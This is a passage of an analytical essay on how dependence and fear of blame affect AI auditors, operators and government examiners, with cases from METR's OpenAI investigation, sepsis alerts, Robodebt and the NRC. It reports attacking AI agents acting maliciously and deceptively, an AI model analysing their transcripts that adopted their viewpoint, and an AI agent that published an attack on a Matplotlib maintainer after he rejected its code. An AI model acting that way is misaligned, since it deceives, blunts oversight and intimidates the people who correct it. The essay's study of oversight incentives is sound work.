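OpenAI's comments covered more than secrets. METR sent OpenAI several drafts in August and says it made corrections and changed the report's "structure, emphasis, clarity, and tone" in response. Some of these changes may well have improved the report, but outsiders can't tell because the earlier drafts are not public.

In a footnote, METR admits that the prospect of future work influenced some of its decisions as it drafted and edited the report and negotiated redactions. It depends on good relations with companies, and it knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outside investigators. METR still stands by its substantive claims and conclusions.

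This is rare direct evidence of how dependence affects an auditor's work, but it doesn't prove self-censorship, because METR did not say that it had withheld or softened any particular finding. Its worry was also partly unselfish. Suppose another five serious incidents occur, and a blunt report lowers the chance that a company invites outsiders to investigate each one from 80 to 60 per cent. The expected number of outside investigations falls from four to three. An auditor with no interest in her own career might still tone down a sentence to prevent that. The public would then get a milder account and couldn't judge whether the extra investigation was worth it.

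METR later had more reason to be careful about criticising OpenAI. OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, METR's technical contact during the investigation, about five weeks after the report came out. METR declined to comment on the dismissals to NPR. It was a partner in the assessment programme that OpenAI announced in November, and could have lost that role by criticising the company. It may instead have known too little about the dismissals, or thought a personnel dispute was none of its business.

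### Money and borrowed tools

METR took no fee, as usual, so OpenAI could not threaten to withhold one. It did accept roughly $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models. The investigators needed the models because many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the small chunks of text that models process, which was too much for three people to read in six days.

They therefore left much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. About 5 per cent of the attacking agents had been copies of it. METR found that the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose record it was reading, and in one case failed to make clear that the agent had acted maliciously and deceptively. METR noticed no outright lies but could not rule them out. A rival company's model might have been more independent, but OpenAI would have had to let it read some of its most confidential records.

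An auditor that works with several companies can depend less on any one of them, but the companies may still control what evidence it publishes. For its first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, METR tested internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR, each company received a private report and could then approve which non-public evidence appeared in the public one. If each company withheld its two most embarrassing facts, the public report could make all four look safer than they were, even if every sentence in it was accurate.

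### Promises of wider access

On 12 September 2026, Sam Altman said that OpenAI would follow Anthropic in giving outside evaluators more access. The embedded assessments that OpenAI announced in November partly provide this, since assessors work inside the company instead of receiving selected files. Apollo Research also has the right to report when OpenAI refuses to confirm information, which gives OpenAI more reason not to refuse.

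The assessors still depend on OpenAI, which chose them and can decline to continue the programme because it is voluntary. Access as wide as an employee's would not make an assessor independent, because the company can also end an employee's access when it wants to, and she would have more to lose.

### What an audit duty changes

From 1 January 2028, an Illinois law will require the largest AI developers to undergo an independent audit every year. According to a summary by the law firm Cooley, the requirement applies to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The auditor must judge whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, assess its internal controls and identify any material deviations. Illinois is the first US state to require such audits, and its law also protects whistleblowers.

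| | METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack | Annual audits in Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| Can the company do without an audit? | Yes | No |
| Who selects the auditor? | The company | The company, subject to rules on conflicts of interest |
| Who sets the scope? | The company and METR by agreement; the company chose the dates | The law |
| Who receives the audit report? | The company | The company, a state agency and the attorney general |
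| What does the public get? | A report from which the company could remove non-public information | A summary and a redacted report within 30 days |

The biggest improvement is that a developer can't respond to a harsh audit by giving up audits. METR's fear that its report might discourage companies from inviting any outside reviewers would make little sense where the law requires an audit every year. State officials will also receive the audit report, so cutting an awkward finding from the public version would not hide it from everyone with power over the company.

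But the company can still replace this year's auditor with a more lenient one. If ten firms are qualified and eight of them would report a serious fault, a developer that can question them all before hiring will choose one of the other two. If someone else picked the firm at random, there would be an 80 per cent chance that the firm would report the fault. Researchers tested a similar change with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat.

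Compulsory audits could also make developers press harder for mild wording. Cooley warns that audit reports may become "roadmaps for regulators" and evidence in lawsuits, and advises companies to review the role of legal privilege, which can keep some communications with lawyers out of court. When METR wrote that its conclusions were uncertain, OpenAI faced mainly embarrassment. Under the Illinois law, a sentence about a "material deviation" could lead to a penalty, so a developer's lawyers would probably contest it.

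Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* on 4 December that the White House's SI Force had told developers of the most advanced models to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. With less than four weeks left, companies will probably turn to organisations they already know, which favours auditors who have kept on good terms with them. But a rush for a few qualified auditors also gives those auditors some bargaining power. An auditor with five companies competing for its time can survive losing a client, unlike one that depends on a single large contract.

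*California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* (Washenko, 2026) describes the proposed Assure Act, which would also extend the state's AI rules to more companies. If such a law gave auditors a right to enter, a company could no longer punish a critical auditor by denying them access. But an auditor who worked at a company for years might still come to see problems the way its staff do.

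### Rules for more independent auditors

To reduce the remaining dependence, *Frontier AI Auditing* calls for disclosure of financial ties, standard contracts that stop companies from shopping around for a favourable auditor, and urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they examine. Auditors would choose their own tests and could widen the scope when they found something unexpected. METR, for example, could then have followed the agents' activity past 13 July.

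Companies would keep the right to correct factual errors but not to influence conclusions, though the two are hard to separate in practice. If an auditor writes that a company "ignored" a warning and the company replies that it "considered and rejected" the warning, the reply may be a correction or an attempt to soften the finding. One remedy would be to publish the company's comments beside the auditor's text, with secrets removed, so that readers could see what changed.

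The paper also sorts audits into four levels by how much confidence they justify. At the lowest level, which it considers the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company. At the highest, they could rule out any significant deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to do that. Stating the level would at least stop a company from presenting a brief audit as a full inspection. The paper's contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. These organizations could gain work if audits became more common, although the proposed rules would also restrict them.

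The proposal most likely to change auditors' incentives is a body that audits them and can revoke their accreditation. Suppose an auditor could keep a $1 million contract by softening a serious finding, with a 10 per cent chance that the body would discover this and end the auditor's $20 million business. Softening the finding would cost $2 million on average, more than the contract is worth. However, an auditor that feared for its accreditation might report every minor fault as serious, and regulators would then struggle to pick out the warnings that mattered.

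## Operators who defer to an AI system they could overrule

Operators who make quick, frequent decisions about an AI system's output often accept it even when they have the power to overrule it. A nurse decides many times a week whether to act on an AI system's alert, and she may have a minute to do so, whereas an auditor may have weeks to settle the wording of a report.

### Fear of blame and automation bias

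Two operators can accept the same wrong output for different reasons. One thinks it is wrong but defers because she fears being blamed if she overrules it. The other no longer checks, because the system is usually right. Researchers call his mistake automation bias, which means trusting an automated system more than its record justifies. He doesn't think the output is wrong, so promising to protect him from blame would not change what he does.

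Jeff Breslin, a nurse in Lansing, Michigan, who trains others, finds that newer colleagues who grew up with digital technology often trust the algorithm over their own observations, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses vs. AI*. The article also reports that clinicians warn that nurses who are penalized for overriding AI will start to rely on it more. Fear of being penalized can therefore lead to habitual deference that looks just like automation bias.

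### When a self-protecting operator overrides

Let p be the chance, in the operator's judgement, that the system is wrong in the case before her. If she overrides it and it was right, the blame costs her b1. If she follows it and it was wrong, the blame costs her b2. Assume for now that a correct decision costs her nothing. Overriding then has an expected cost of (1 − p) × b1 and following has an expected cost of p × b2. If she cares only about protecting herself, she overrides when the first is smaller, which means when

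p > b1 / (b1 + b2)

An operator who expects equal blame for wrongly overriding an AI system and wrongly deferring to it will override once she thinks the system is more than 50 per cent likely to be wrong. If she expects four times as much blame for a wrongful override, the threshold rises to 80 per cent, so she will sometimes follow a system that she thinks is probably wrong.

Automation bias lowers an operator's estimate of the chance that an AI system is wrong, while fear of blame raises how high that estimate must be before he overrules the system. Suppose an output is 70 per cent likely to be wrong. An operator who would overrule at 50 per cent but puts the chance of error at only 10 per cent accepts the output because he trusts the system too much. An operator who correctly puts the chance at 70 per cent but would overrule only at 80 per cent accepts it out of fear. An employer could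 tell the two cases apart by having operators privately record their estimates before they act.

The threshold can be high even if the official penalties are equal. An override usually carries the operator's name, while a wrongly accepted output may look like the system's mistake or never be discovered. If managers discover every wrongful override but only a quarter of wrongly accepted outputs, b1 is in effect four times b2.

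Even a correct override can burden the operator, who may have to fill in a form or wake a doctor. If every override adds a burden of c, the threshold becomes (b1 + c) / (b1 + b2). With b1 and b2 both at 10 and c at 4, it rises from 50 to 70 per cent. If c is as large as b2, she never overrides, even when she is certain the system is wrong.

A high threshold for overruling the system is sometimes right for the people affected. If missing a real infection does 19 times as much harm as a needless blood test, a nurse should follow an alert unless she is more than 95 per cent sure it is false. Fear of blame does damage when the blame for each mistake is out of proportion to the harm it causes.

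### Nurses and sepsis alerts

Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in Sacramento, got an alert that a patient had sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. She was sure it was wrong because the algorithm had not taken his leukaemia into account. She believed she needed a doctor's approval to override the alert and could face discipline if she was mistaken, according to Becker's Hospital Review. She drew his blood despite the risk of infecting him, and the test was negative.

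UC Davis disputes her account of the rules. It says the protocol is recommended, not required, and that a nurse who overrides an algorithm faces no discipline unless her decision is "blatantly against standards of care." A nurse who has a minute to decide may not be sure what that exception covers. Still, drawing the blood may have been the right decision despite the negative test, since missing sepsis can kill a patient.

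Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* describes an AI sepsis alert that led a charge nurse to order intravenous fluids for an elderly woman with very low blood pressure. Adam Hart, an emergency nurse in Henderson, Nevada, saw a dialysis catheter and warned that her failing kidneys could not cope, so the fluid might end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to go ahead because of the alert. Hart refused, and a doctor who overheard the argument prescribed a drug instead. The hospital would not discuss the case but said that AI "supports, not supersedes" its staff's judgement.

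Following the alert could have done far more harm in Hart's case than in Beebe's, so he needed less certainty to justify refusing. A hospital that punished every departure from a sepsis protocol equally would ignore this difference. Hart also had to defy a colleague, who had ordered him to follow the alert under the protocol.

Becker's Hospital Review describes a survey of 1,042 nurses by National Nurses United, the largest union of registered nurses in the US, in which 24 per cent said AI had prompted them to make choices they believed were against patients' interests. Of those, 17 per cent could override it, 31 per cent could not, and 34 per cent needed permission from a doctor or supervisor. In the union's 2024 survey of more than 2,300 nurses, 40 per cent of those whose workplaces used scores to predict patients' outcomes or complications said they could not change a score.

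These answers mostly show that nurses lack the authority to change scores they disagree with, which is different from deferring to scores they could change. The union also wants hospitals to stop introducing AI for now, and nurses who share that view may have been more likely to respond.

### naviHealth's 1 per cent target

Staff at naviHealth, owned by the insurer UnitedHealth, used an algorithm to predict how long patients would need to stay in a nursing home after leaving hospital. In 2023 the news site STAT reported that managers had pressed them to follow its predictions almost exactly or face dismissal. STAT's summary of its reporting, in the Online Journalism Awards' *Denied by AI*, describes an overall target of keeping stays within 1 per cent of the predicted days. UnitedHealth and naviHealth repeatedly told STAT that the algorithm was only a guide.

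A target like that leaves little room for judgement. If managers applied it to one employee with 50 patients, each predicted to stay 17 days, she would have a margin of 8.5 days on a total of 850. If she gave one patient an extra week, she would have a day and a half left for the other 49, unless she sent someone else home early. The algorithm might still officially be a guide, because no rule would forbid her to depart from it in a particular case.

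Employees told STAT that the technology was usurping their medical discretion even when patients obviously still needed care, so automation bias does not explain their complaints. They feared a penalty for departing from the prediction whether or not they were right, so the penalty would apply to every override, like c in the formula. If nobody at the company would blame them for ending a stay too early, they had no selfish reason to override. However, STAT relied partly on employees who were unhappy enough to talk to reporters, and its summary does not include how often staff approved a stay they thought too short.

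### What mock jurors blame doctors for

Doctors may also fear a lawsuit. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2020), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, asked 2,000 US adults to judge a doctor who had received treatment advice from an AI system. Each participant read one of four versions, in which the AI recommended either standard or non-standard care and the doctor either accepted or rejected the advice. The patient was harmed in every version. When the AI had recommended standard care, participants were more lenient towards a doctor who accepted the advice. When it had recommended non-standard care, they were not similarly lenient towards a doctor who rejected it.

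Doctors who reject conventional AI advice take a legal risk, but those who follow unconventional AI advice may face less risk than many lawyers had assumed. In Relias Media's *Artificial Intelligence Viewed Favorably by Juries, Research Suggests*, Stremitzer says that a doctor who strongly believes the AI is wrong should still reject its advice, because doing so could prevent harm.

In a 2025 experiment with more than 1,300 participants, Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues studied how AI use affects radiologists' legal liability (Brown University, *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, 2025; Medicine@Brown, 2025). In one scenario, a radiologist had missed a brain bleed and the patient sued. The researchers varied what the AI had found and told some participants how often it was wrong.

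| What participants read | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed it, and participants learned how often its all-clears are wrong | 34% |
| The AI found the bleed | 73% |

These figures roughly measure the blame for a missed bleed, but a radiologist also needs to know the blame for a false alarm. Suppose a patient who has an unnecessary scan wins a lawsuit 5 per cent of the time. For an AI warning, b1 is then 73 and b2 is 5, so a self-protecting radiologist rejects it only if she is at least 94 per cent sure it is false. For an all-clear, b1 is 5 and b2 is 50, so she overrides it if she sees at least a 9 per cent chance of a bleed. Fear of lawsuits would therefore make her defer to the AI's warnings but not to its all-clears, and patients would get more scans.

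A follow-up study, published in March 2026, tested whether the order of work matters. The researchers again gave mock jurors a malpractice case, as Penn State's *How AI-integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* explains. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* reports that 75 per cent found fault with a radiologist who had read the images once, with the AI's help, but only 53 per cent did so if the radiologist had read them both before and after seeing the AI's result. Reading twice would protect radiologists but hardly change their incentive to defer. With blame for a false alarm still at 5, the threshold for rejecting a warning falls only from 94 to 91 per cent.

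Mock jurors read a short description and usually decide alone, without hearing expert witnesses. Few real malpractice claims reach a jury. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told Medical Economics (2025) that for now the safest use of AI is to confirm a doctor's judgement. She expects that as AI becomes more accurate and more common, jurors may come to see following it as the reasonable choice. An operator who overrides a very good system would then need stronger evidence, which is fair, but would also face more suspicion when right to doubt it.

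### Poland's profiling of the unemployed

From 2014 to 2019, Polish employment offices used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups with different access to help. People in the third group could not use most of the offices' programmes. Staff could correct the algorithm's choice if they justified the change in the computer system. *Czy algorytmy wprowadzają w błąd?* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska, 2021) reports that staff accepted 99.4 per cent of the algorithm's results in the first six months, and that 51.7 per cent of staff never made a correction.

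An acceptance rate that high could mean that staff agreed with the algorithm, trusted it too much or were afraid to correct it. In 2019, researchers asked one employee at each of 190 offices what they did when a result seemed wrong, which helps to separate agreement from the other two explanations. Eighteen per cent always corrected it, 40 per cent usually did, 9 per cent did about half the time, 24 per cent usually left it alone and 9 per cent never corrected it. A third of respondents therefore usually or always accepted results they doubted, which is deference rather than automation bias.

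The survey figures do not show how much of this deference came from fear. *Time to Question if We Should* (Delobelle, Scott and colleagues) cites Poland as an example of employers monitoring job counsellors, because the system recorded each time they overruled it. But counsellors also had to write a justification, and a busy one might have deferred to save time rather than out of fear. Unemployed people had no formal way to challenge their classification, so staff had little reason to expect blame for leaving a mistake in place. With that expected blame (b2) close to zero, even a little paperwork could stop a self-protecting employee from correcting anything.

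The correction rate may also understate how much judgement staff used. Staff interviewed the unemployed person and entered most of the answers that the algorithm scored. An employee who disliked the likely result could have recorded an answer differently, and the system would have shown no override.

*From Satisficing to Artificing*, based on in-depth interviews with front-line officials outside Poland, finds that they rarely deferred to the AI tool. Most combined it with their own judgement, and the next most common response was to ignore it. Officials who are free to do this may be more willing to give interviews, but the finding is still a reason for caution about generalising from Poland.

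More overrides do not always lead to better decisions. In a large experiment, Gaudeul found that a discriminatory AI swayed overseers towards discrimination, but overseers also overrode a fair AI to suit their own prejudices. An employer that rewarded staff simply for disagreeing with a system could end up with worse decisions.

Operators can also accept a prediction but use it in an unexpected way. Arni and Körtner (2026), in *Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment*, gave employment caseworkers predictions of how long each job seeker would stay out of work, aiming to direct more effort to those at risk of long-term unemployment. The caseworkers, who kept the final say, revised their beliefs and changed what they did, but not in the intended way, and an override rate would not have shown this.

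### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that the nearest human operator can protect an automated system much as a car's crumple zone protects passengers by absorbing the force of a crash. When the system fails, the operator takes the moral and legal blame, even if she had little control, and the technology's reputation survives.

On 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver sat at the wheel to monitor the car and take over in an emergency. According to Elish, Uber's software failed to recognise the pedestrian correctly, and the car's built-in emergency braking was off while that software was driving. Police said the driver had been streaming a television show on her phone. Within days, the local police chief said that Uber would probably not be at fault and that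 the driver might face charges.

Prosecutors found no basis in 2019 for criminal charges against Uber. In 2020, prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Federal investigators had named her distraction as the probable cause of the crash, but also faulted Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and not guarding against complacency.

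The driver was only partly a scapegoat, since she could have watched the road. She also wasn't deferring to the car, because she had not judged that it was wrong. But Uber had given her a job that people do badly. Elish cites decades of research showing that attention fades when a machine does most of the work, and that people are poor at taking over at the last moment.

Blaming operators need not make them more deferential. The Uber safety driver was blamed for failing to step in, which raises b2 and should make other safety drivers quicker to brake. After the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, the press blamed operators for shutting off pumps that had started automatically, although their instruments had misled them about the water level. Blame for stepping in raises b1. If b1 and b2 both double, the threshold for overriding stays the same, but the job becomes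 twice as risky, and a careful person may decide not to take it.

Elish does not think the operator is blamed after every accident. In the mid-1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses, and blame fell on its manufacturer. The technicians could not have known that the machine had malfunctioned, and investigators had months to trace the fault before the accidents became widely known. In the Uber case, video of the driver looking down was on television within days.

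### What Article 14 leaves open

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, including some used in hiring and welfare. Under Article 14, companies must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse their output, and stop them. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

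These duties do not apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act gives operators the authority to overrule a system but doesn't settle who bears the consequences of doing so. An employer could install a stop button, train staff to use it, and still mark them down for every wrongful stop. Training about automation bias may correct an operator's estimate of how likely the system is to be wrong, but it doesn't reduce the penalty for a wrongful stop. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a report from the European Data Protection Supervisor, questions the assumptions that operators have the authority to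 decide and suitable means to override a system.

Green (2021) argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that people often cannot do what oversight policies expect of them. Requiring oversight can make a flawed algorithm look acceptable and shift responsibility onto front-line staff. This is a strong reason to test a system before use, but operators still have value. Hart's refusal to follow a sepsis protocol, for example, may have saved a patient from a dangerous treatment.

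### A survey about reporting harmful AI

An operator who overrides a system may also want to report the fault. In 2026, HRreview's *Employees ‘stay silent’ over harmful AI errors at work* reported that fear of retaliation made three in ten employees feel unsafe telling their employer about harmful or unethical behaviour by AI. The figure comes from a survey of 2,400 executives and employees in the UK by Writer, which sells an AI platform to businesses and therefore has a commercial interest in persuading employers that their present tools and controls are inadequate.

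HRreview contrasts the three in ten employees who did not feel safe raising concerns about AI with the 90 per cent of executives who believed employees were comfortable doing so. The gap may be smaller than it looks. If the other 70 per cent do feel safe, an executive who says employees are generally comfortable is right about most of them.

In the same survey, 28 per cent of employees had seen AI produce something dangerously wrong, unethical or biased at work. HRreview does not report how many of them were also afraid to report it, so the survey is evidence that many employees expect retaliation, but it does not measure how many faults went unreported.

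### Threats from AI systems

In February 2026 an AI agent appeared to retaliate against a person who had overruled it. Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer who helps maintain Matplotlib, a popular free tool for drawing charts in Python. He closed a code change proposed by an agent called MJ Rathbun, under a policy requiring human contributors. According to The Decoder's *An AI agent got its code rejected*, the agent then researched his background and published a post attacking his character and accusing him of "gatekeeping".

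It is unclear how far the agent acted alone. Willison (2026) considered it autonomous enough to have answered the rejection with a link to its own blog post. But 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* calls it an "alleged AI agent" and points out that people had posed as agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The distinction may have made little difference to Shambaugh's reputation, since readers could find the post regardless of who had decided to write it.

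An attack like this penalises a rejection even when the rejection is right, so it works like c in the formula. Even if only one rejection in 100 provoked an attack, a maintainer who turned down 100 agents a year would have a 63 per cent chance of suffering at least one that year. A volunteer can avoid the risk by accepting doubtful code, leaving requests unanswered or giving up the role.

Shambaugh responded publicly to the attack on his blog, and Actuarial Review's *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution* describes how the story spread around the world. The attention probably helped him defend himself, but if such attacks become common, later victims may get no attention.

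One maintainer's response is weak evidence of how others reacted, and no study appears to have measured whether such attacks change overseers' behaviour. Researchers could compare how often maintainers of similar projects rejected code from agents before and after February 2026, and have independent programmers check whether the accepted code was sound. The number and quality of agents' submissions may also have changed over that period, so researchers would need to ask maintainers privately whether they had accepted code from an agent that they would have rejected from a person.

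## Government examiners and public officials

A government examiner who finds a fault in a company's product does not depend on the company for her pay, and civil service rules often make her hard to dismiss. But her superiors can deny her a promotion or give someone else the interesting work. They may answer to a minister who has promised savings or faster growth and does not want to hear that a programme should stop.

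A company can also complain to an examiner's superiors, while people harmed by a fault she missed usually don't know that she missed it. Suppose she criticises companies in 20 reports and clears them in 20 others, and two of the critical reports and four of the clearances are wrong. If companies contest ten of the critical reports and nobody contests the clearances, her director hears only that she is too strict, although she makes twice as many mistakes in the companies' favour.

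An examiner may also hope for a better-paid job in the industry later, which could make her either more lenient or stricter. A company might not hire someone who had embarrassed it, but its rivals might value an examiner known for finding faults, because she could help them pass their own inspections.

### Bank examiners in New York

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York supervises some of the largest American banks. In 2009, after the financial crisis, its president hired David Beim, a Columbia business professor and former banker, to review that supervision. Central Banking's *New York Fed consultant slams bank's ‘intensely deferential' regulatory culture* reports that Beim accused the New York Fed of discouraging independent thinking and being "surprisingly bland" in enforcing its rules against big banks. He found that employees who spoke out were "frequently hammered down".

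According to Common Dreams' *Inside New York Fed Secret Recordings and Culture Clash* (2014), Beim's team held nothing back because their report was supposed to stay inside the bank. The report later became public, so future reviewers who are promised confidentiality may not trust the promise.

Carmen Segarra, who joined the New York Fed after Beim's review, examined Goldman Sachs and concluded that it had no firm-wide policy on conflicts of interest. In March 2012 a group of examiners agreed that Goldman's procedures were inadequate and voted to downgrade a confidential rating, according to Truthdig's *Regulator Says She Was Fired for Not Covering Up Goldman Sachs’ Conflicts*. Segarra says her superiors told her to change her finding and dismissed her that May because she refused. The New York Fed has said it dismissed her for poor performance.

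The fired New York Fed examiner sued under a 1989 law protecting bank examiners, but the courts never decided which account was true. ProPublica's *Judge Tosses Retaliation Lawsuit by Fired N.Y. Fed Examiner* reports the judge's view that the law covers someone who "discloses protected information to a third party", but not someone whose employer asks her to alter it. Insurance Journal (2014) reports that the judge also found no adequate link between her disclosure of Goldman's alleged violations and her dismissal, and did not let her amend the claim. An appeals court upheld the decision in September 2015 and was particularly dismissive of her attempt to hold three New York Fed employees responsible, the Associated Press reported.

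The judge read that law as not protecting an examiner who merely refused to soften a finding, which is what a conscientious examiner would normally do first. Colleagues who followed the case could learn this without knowing whether Segarra was right about Goldman or her dismissal.

### Fear or capture

Examiners can also go easy on a company because they have come to share the industry's view, which is known as capture. Legal protection may help an examiner who thinks a fault is serious but writes "moderate" out of fear. It will not change what a captured examiner writes, because she believes the fault is moderate.

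Beim's findings fit both explanations. Employees who expected others to hammer them down had reason to be afraid, but examiners may also defer to banks because they admire them. Some remedies for poor supervision could make capture more likely. In a 1997 review, Beim had advised the New York Fed to spend more time understanding the banks' businesses and to monitor them continuously instead of relying on one year-end examination. Both changes would help examiners find faults but also bring them closer to the people they examine.

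The examiners' vote to downgrade Goldman is evidence against complete capture, since a captured group would have had little reason to vote that way. It is weaker evidence about whether they were afraid, because they voted together and the rating was confidential.

Comparing examiners' private ratings with their signed report can reveal fear but not capture, because captured examiners believe what they sign. To look for capture, a regulator could ask newcomers to assess the same evidence as the resident team. If the residents privately rate three of ten faults as serious and the newcomers rate eight as serious, capture is a likely reason. The residents could also know more about the firm, so someone would have to check later which faults caused harm.

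### Formal disagreement at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects nuclear power plants, has had a formal way for its staff to disagree for about 50 years. An NRC history dates the differing professional opinion process to about 1976, apparently after some employees had raised technical concerns in public. Together with two related channels, it gives an employee several steps:

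1. She discusses the problem with colleagues or her supervisor, or uses the open-door policy to take it to another manager.
2. If she has to review a draft document and disagrees with it, she can file a "non-concurrence", and the agency must answer in writing.
3. If the answer does not satisfy her, or the dispute concerns a decision she was not assigned to review, she can file a differing professional opinion.
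4. A panel examines her opinion and advises a senior manager, who decides. She can appeal to a more senior official.

Lochbaum (2015), in *Chillin’ at the NRC*, uses an inspection of the Oconee nuclear plant to show how the two formal channels differ. An inspector who had not worked on the inspection and disagreed with the report could file a differing professional opinion but not a non-concurrence.

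The process guarantees an employee an answer, which should help if she stays silent because she thinks speaking up is futile. But she has to sign a written objection to her agency's position, and her colleagues and superiors judge it. In a staff survey, the NRC Office of the Inspector General, the agency's internal watchdog, found that employees worried about negative consequences if they used either formal channel and lacked confidence in senior management.

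*The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and Safety Culture*, by the Union of Concerned Scientists, collects several survey results. The group campaigns for stricter nuclear safety and chose figures that support its criticism of the commission.

| Survey finding | Share of NRC staff |
|---|---|
| Could not report a suspected violation of law for fear of reprisal (2015) | 13% |
| Would be willing to raise a safety concern through a differing professional opinion | 15% |
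| Thought their co-workers would not use the non-concurrence process | 53% |

The first figure, which had risen every year since 2010, is the only one of the three that measures fear directly. An engineer who would not file a differing professional opinion may be afraid, or she may expect to settle the matter by talking to her supervisor. The last figure measures people's beliefs about their colleagues, which could be wrong.

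In January 2018 the NRC circulated a 100-page internal study of reprisal and chilling effects by Renee Pedersen, who had managed both formal channels for many years and retired that month. Utility Dive reports that it included surveys from 2013 and 2016 of employees who had filed differing professional opinions. Lochbaum (2018), in *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment*, concluded from the study that the agency had the kind of problem it polices at power plants. Because Pedersen knew these channels better than almost anyone, her study is harder to dismiss than criticism from a campaign group. Still, employees' own accounts cannot establish whether a poor appraisal was a reprisal. The manager may have had other reasons for it, and people who lost an argument may be more likely to suspect a penalty.

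The NRC's staff have since come under more political pressure. In May 2025 President Donald Trump ordered the agency to reorganise, cut staff and decide on new reactors within 18 months, and in June he dismissed one of its commissioners, Christopher Hanson. That month the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, a group that promotes advanced reactors, held a workshop for former commissioners, senior leaders and staff. The group's *Report on Improving NRC Organizational Culture* (2025) records that one of the workshop's four sessions covered how to improve differing professional opinions and document reviews. The workshop's rules barred participants from revealing who had said what.

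No published survey appears to show whether these changes have made NRC staff less willing to disagree. Counting formal opinions would not be enough to tell, because the number can fall for other reasons. If 3,000 employees file ten opinions one year and 2,400 file eight the next, the rate is the same. Staff who are short of time may also file fewer opinions without being any more afraid.

### Robodebt

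From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government used an automated scheme, now known as Robodebt, to reclaim welfare payments. The system took the income that employers had reported to the tax office, often for a whole year, and averaged it across fortnights. If people had declared less than this average, they had to prove it wrong or repay the difference in benefits.

Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half, truthfully declaring no income. Her A$26,000 averages A$1,000 a fortnight over the year. The system would treat her as having earned A$1,000 in every fortnight she was out of work, and would raise a debt against her for benefits she was entitled to.

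The law required officials to use people's actual fortnightly income, and several lawyers saw the problem with the Robodebt scheme. The Royal Commission's overview, reproduced in Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023), describes how officials responded.

| Date | Legal doubt | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Lawyers at the Department of Social Services warned that averaging might not be lawful | A briefing told ministers that the law would have to change, but the Cabinet proposal left out averaging and said no legislation was necessary |
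| Early 2017 | The Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, asked whether the scheme was legal | The department supplied a new opinion in favour of averaging, and later a false explanation of why it differed from the 2014 advice |
| August 2018 | An outside law firm's draft advice said averaging was not permissible | Nobody finalised the draft or acted on it |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General advised that averages alone could not prove a debt | In November the government stopped relying on them alone |

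The government eventually repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts totalling A$1.75 billion.

Some officials kept quiet or left because of pressure from above. The Australian Associated Press reported that one witness, Ms Fredericks, described an instruction to stick to talking points and a culture of not telling senior officials unwelcome news. Macdonald (2023) notes in *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* that some anonymous public servants felt silenced after voicing concerns and left the public service. The Royal Commission also found that the 2017 opinion was influenced by pressure on the lawyer who wrote it.

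A later disciplinary inquiry found that 12 current and former officials had broken the public service's code of conduct 97 times. *Centralised Code of Conduct Inquiry Taskforce* (2024), from the Australian Public Service Commission, concludes that intimidating leaders discouraged employees from giving full advice about risks. Several of the people under investigation also described workplaces hostile to critical analysis, but they had an obvious reason to blame the culture, and the inquiry noted how often very senior officials blamed their peers or junior staff.

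Silence from senior officials also misled their staff. Junior employees forwarded important emails without saying why they mattered, and took the lack of a reply as approval. One official received about 4,000 emails a month and so could easily have missed a warning that the sender believed had been accepted.

### What Robodebt officials were not afraid of

Fear does not explain everything that went wrong. The Royal Commission referred six people to Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission, which found that two had engaged in corrupt conduct and four had not. Its report, *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), describes how one official intentionally misled colleagues in another department in 2015 by telling them the scheme would not involve averaging, and how the other intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The Anti-Corruption Commission referred neither for prosecution because it lacked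 enough admissible evidence.

The commission also accepted that two officials who had worked on the scheme honestly believed it did not need a change in the law, because staff had long used averaging as a last resort. Two others first thought the law would have to change but later changed their minds, so their silence after that was not self-censorship. The branch that designed the scheme was profoundly ignorant of welfare law, according to the commission, and a senior official put unreasonable pressure on her staff to deliver the scheme quickly.

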